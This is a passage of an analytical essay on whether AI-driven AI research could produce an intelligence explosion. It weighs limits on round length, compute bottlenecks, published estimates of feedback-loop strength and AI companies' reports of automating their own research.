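| 1 year | 8 times | 16 times | 32 times |
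| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times | 256 times |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times | 8,192 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 262,144 times | About a billion times |

If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, however short, there can be no singularity. But a short minimum would still allow growth that people would find hard to tell from one. How dangerous or useful an intelligence explosion would be therefore depends on how short a round can get.

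### What sets the shortest round

Whether AI improving AI can lead to a singularity depends on what the AI is improving. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Designing a better training process for the next model takes months, and designing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Ord expects the fastest of these improvement loops to run out of gains soonest because they change so little of the system, as when an AI rewrites its scaffold but leaves the model unchanged.

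Suppose a new model requires nine months of research followed by three months of training. If AI did the research a hundred times as fast, it would take less than three days, but the round would still take just over three months. If developers used what they learned to make training four times as efficient, they could either train an equally good model in about three weeks or train a better one in three months. Adding chips shortens training only up to a point, because its steps have to run one after another.

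Experiments take time as well. Some training methods work on small models and fail on large ones, so researchers may have to train a fairly large model to find out whether an idea works.

Chip making is slower still. Thorstad notes that better hardware requires steps such as mining materials, building factories and equipment, and supplying large amounts of energy. He accepts that people may speed these up, but finds it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Solomonoff's example is therefore least realistic in its original form, because faster computers have to be manufactured.

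If training a new model takes at least weeks or months, the mind with a data centre and a week could not train even one successor. It could improve its scaffold, adjust its parameters with some further training and write more efficient code for its chips. Each of these might help a lot once, but the mind would not have time for a runaway sequence of ever better successors.

### Phases and ceilings

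Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through these phases:

1. People do the research, and AI's ability grows exponentially at the familiar rate.
2. AI takes over more of the research, and the rounds get shorter. Growth is now faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

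The curve would look like a singularity only while the rounds are getting shorter. The later exponential phase could still be very disruptive. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the world would get ten years' worth of progress every year.

How intelligent AI can become by improving itself is a separate question from how fast it improves. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best program for the same hardware. An AI may also lack training data on subjects that people seldom write about. Ord adds that self-improvement might stall before reaching these limits because of a weakness in the AI that started it.

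An intelligence explosion might end with the best neural network that anyone could train on the available data and chips. This is a much weaker claim than the assumption people sometimes make, that the result would be a perfectly rational mind. Two explosions that started from different AIs might also end at different levels of intelligence.

### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

Thorstad is willing to assume that AI could reach roughly human intelligence, but he doubts that self-improving AI would then quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim and thinks its advocates have not provided the strong evidence it requires.

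Much of Thorstad's case rests on evidence that research usually becomes less productive over time. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. Semiconductor researchers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip from 1971 to 2014, but their productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. He expects AI researchers to have the same problem, because even a better angler would be fishing in the same pond.

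He is right that ideas get harder to find, but the semiconductor figures are less discouraging than they look. At one doubling every two years, there were between 21 and 22 doublings in the period, so each took only about 14% more research than the one before. In Solomonoff's example, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next would take 57% as long despite needing 14% more work. All the doublings together would take about 4.7 years instead of four, so diminishing returns on this scale would delay the singularity by about eight months. The work that faster thinking cannot shorten, which the example leaves out, is a larger obstacle.

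Thorstad also argues that a single slow step is enough to hold back the whole process, so rapid self-improvement requires developers to overcome every major bottleneck. This is a strong argument against growth continuing through a thousandfold or millionfold increase, but a weaker one against research running five or ten times as fast for a period, which is possible even if a tenth of the work stays slow.

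He also objects that more computing power brings diminishing returns. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing has brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million in fifty years, and he asks in what sense computers have become 33 million times as intelligent.

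Ord shows that part of this contrast depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. It is not obvious which scale measures ability better. The choice does not affect whether there is a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm, and vice versa. Thorstad's question still applies to anyone who calls a mind "a thousand times as intelligent" without saying what they are counting.

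He also disputes Chalmers's claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. One early success cannot show that the same returns will last through dozens of rounds. He adds that many people may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

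The same caution applies to evidence of slowing progress. Ord shows that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from the returns over a limited period, because slow growth can later speed up. Thorstad gives good reasons not to call an explosion likely from Good's argument alone. To estimate how likely one is, researchers need to measure AI research itself.

### Whether scarce computing stops the loop

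AI researchers would need chips for experiments as well as to run on, which the simplest models of AI improving AI leave out. If efficiency gains let a company run a million AI researchers on the chips it already has, those researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to test their ideas.

How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, as a cook can use oil when butter runs out. If it is below 1, the scarce input sets a limit, as extra left shoes are no use without right ones. The table shows what happens to research output if thinking increases and the computing for experiments stays the same, assuming that the two start out equally important:

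| Increase in thinking | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 266 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 times | About 250,000 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing per researcher, they can presumably substitute computing for researchers. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would allow an explosion if ideas do not get harder to find too quickly.

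Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the fact that experiments need more computing as models grow. If a company doubles its research computing but its best model takes ten times as much computing to train, it can run fewer full-scale experiments than before. With this adjustment, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas became easier to find as research advanced, which they consider fairly implausible.

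The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They did not know how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The two sources may not count the same things, but their ratios of research to training computing differ by a factor of 27. If the true ratio also changed over time, the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

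People who expect a fast intelligence explosion can answer that clever researchers need fewer large experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size reliably predict what will happen at full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. But researchers can make this gain only once, so to escape the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes an intermediate position on technological research in general. It models research effort as a product of thinking and physical inputs, and gives thinking an exponent of 0.7 because wages make up about 70% of research spending. A thousand times as much thinking with the same equipment would then produce 126 times as much research effort. That share reflects how people do research today, so it may not hold after such a large change.

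The supply of chips for training could limit progress even if experiments do not. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements to AI software helped large models much more than small ones. If that is generally true, better software will stop helping much unless companies also keep building larger clusters. But the pattern might exist because researchers expected more computing power every year and looked for methods that would use it. In that case, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might find different improvements.

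Computing power also need not stay fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues published a model in 2026 in which the strengths of several feedback loops add up. As Cunningham and colleagues explain it, better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to still better AI. Suppose growth accelerates once the total strength reaches 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 and a revenue and chips loop with a strength of 0.4 would then be enough together, though neither would be enough alone.

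An explosion that runs through the economy could be very large, and it answers the objection that chips are scarce, but it would be slower and hard to complete in a week. Companies have to build factories, power stations and data centres, and people can object. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

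### Estimates of the loop's strength

Several researchers have estimated how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. In Jones's model this number is λ divided by β, so growth can accelerate only if it is above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill:

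| Software studied | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Mainly the running of language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

All the best estimates are near the threshold, and only one of the ranges lies entirely on one side of it. In Tadepalli's figures, AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the companies' staff grew about 2.4-fold, so efficiency grew only slightly faster than the effort put into it.

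Tadepalli objects that the usual models treat a large number of weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, a singularity requires AI to become cheaper to run and also learn to do more kinds of research task. If it only becomes cheaper, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If it only learns new tasks, the same computing power has to be divided among more and more of them.

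To estimate how quickly AI is learning new research tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives an estimate of 3.45 on the table's scale, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

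AI met both conditions in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew on the range of published evidence. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The result mostly reflects uncertainty about efficiency. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress in efficiency, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The figure for new tasks is probably less reliable. It extrapolates from 96 tasks, mostly in software, to all of AI research. Ord points out that even a model with an infinite time horizon would only be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, and might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Tadepalli also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments and training. If those are a serious bottleneck, an explosion is less likely than the simulations suggest.

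Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive AI would have to make researchers. They use an index of AI ability from Epoch AI, on which doubling either the training computation or the software's efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain has to roughly double the research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

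The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025, when AI did little for engineers, and the release of Opus 4.8. In a company survey, staff said that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

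But 9% is an average over the whole period. If the entire gain came from the last eight points, each was worth about 19%, above the threshold. If staff were really only twice as productive, the average was about 4%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call their calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

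A loop that passes the threshold might produce only a short burst of progress. AI is especially good at improvements that a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI could improve faster and faster at mathematics, programming and optimising itself, but only slowly at work that is harder to check.

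### What AI companies report

Most of the evidence about AI's role in AI research comes from the companies that build it, and outsiders can check little of it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, until 2023 the company's staff wrote code much as staff at other technology companies did. They then began to copy short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit whole files.

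According to the same account, as Cunningham and colleagues report, the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In the account's comparison of Claude with human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision about what to do next in a research project 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. If this result holds up outside the company, it matters more than the amount of code, because choosing what to try is the part of research that people often expect AI to learn last.

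Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, the company calculates this by dividing the work into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time it takes, and rating how far AI has automated it. Anthropic used its own models to do the rating and has published neither the list of categories nor the individual ratings.

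Even a rise from 1% to 26% in six months could have only a small effect on the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. This fits the company's own measures in the last section, which showed no sustained doubling in its pace. By the same arithmetic, AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace, and 90% to make it ten times as fast.

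OpenAI has mainly reported how much AI its researchers use. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's use of AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. He guesses that the steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Such spending suggests that researchers find the models useful, but it does not measure research output.

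Other studies, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, give a mixed picture of how well AI does research. In a 2025 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, AI's ideas for AI research earned high ratings compared with people's. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), by Trehan and Chopra, describes four attempts to have AI do research on its own and reports a range of weaknesses, both in judging ideas and in carrying them out. Four attempts are too few to show how common these weaknesses are, and newer models may have fewer of them. In Tadepalli's model, such weaknesses would matter a great deal, because the tasks that AI cannot do end up limiting the pace of all the research.
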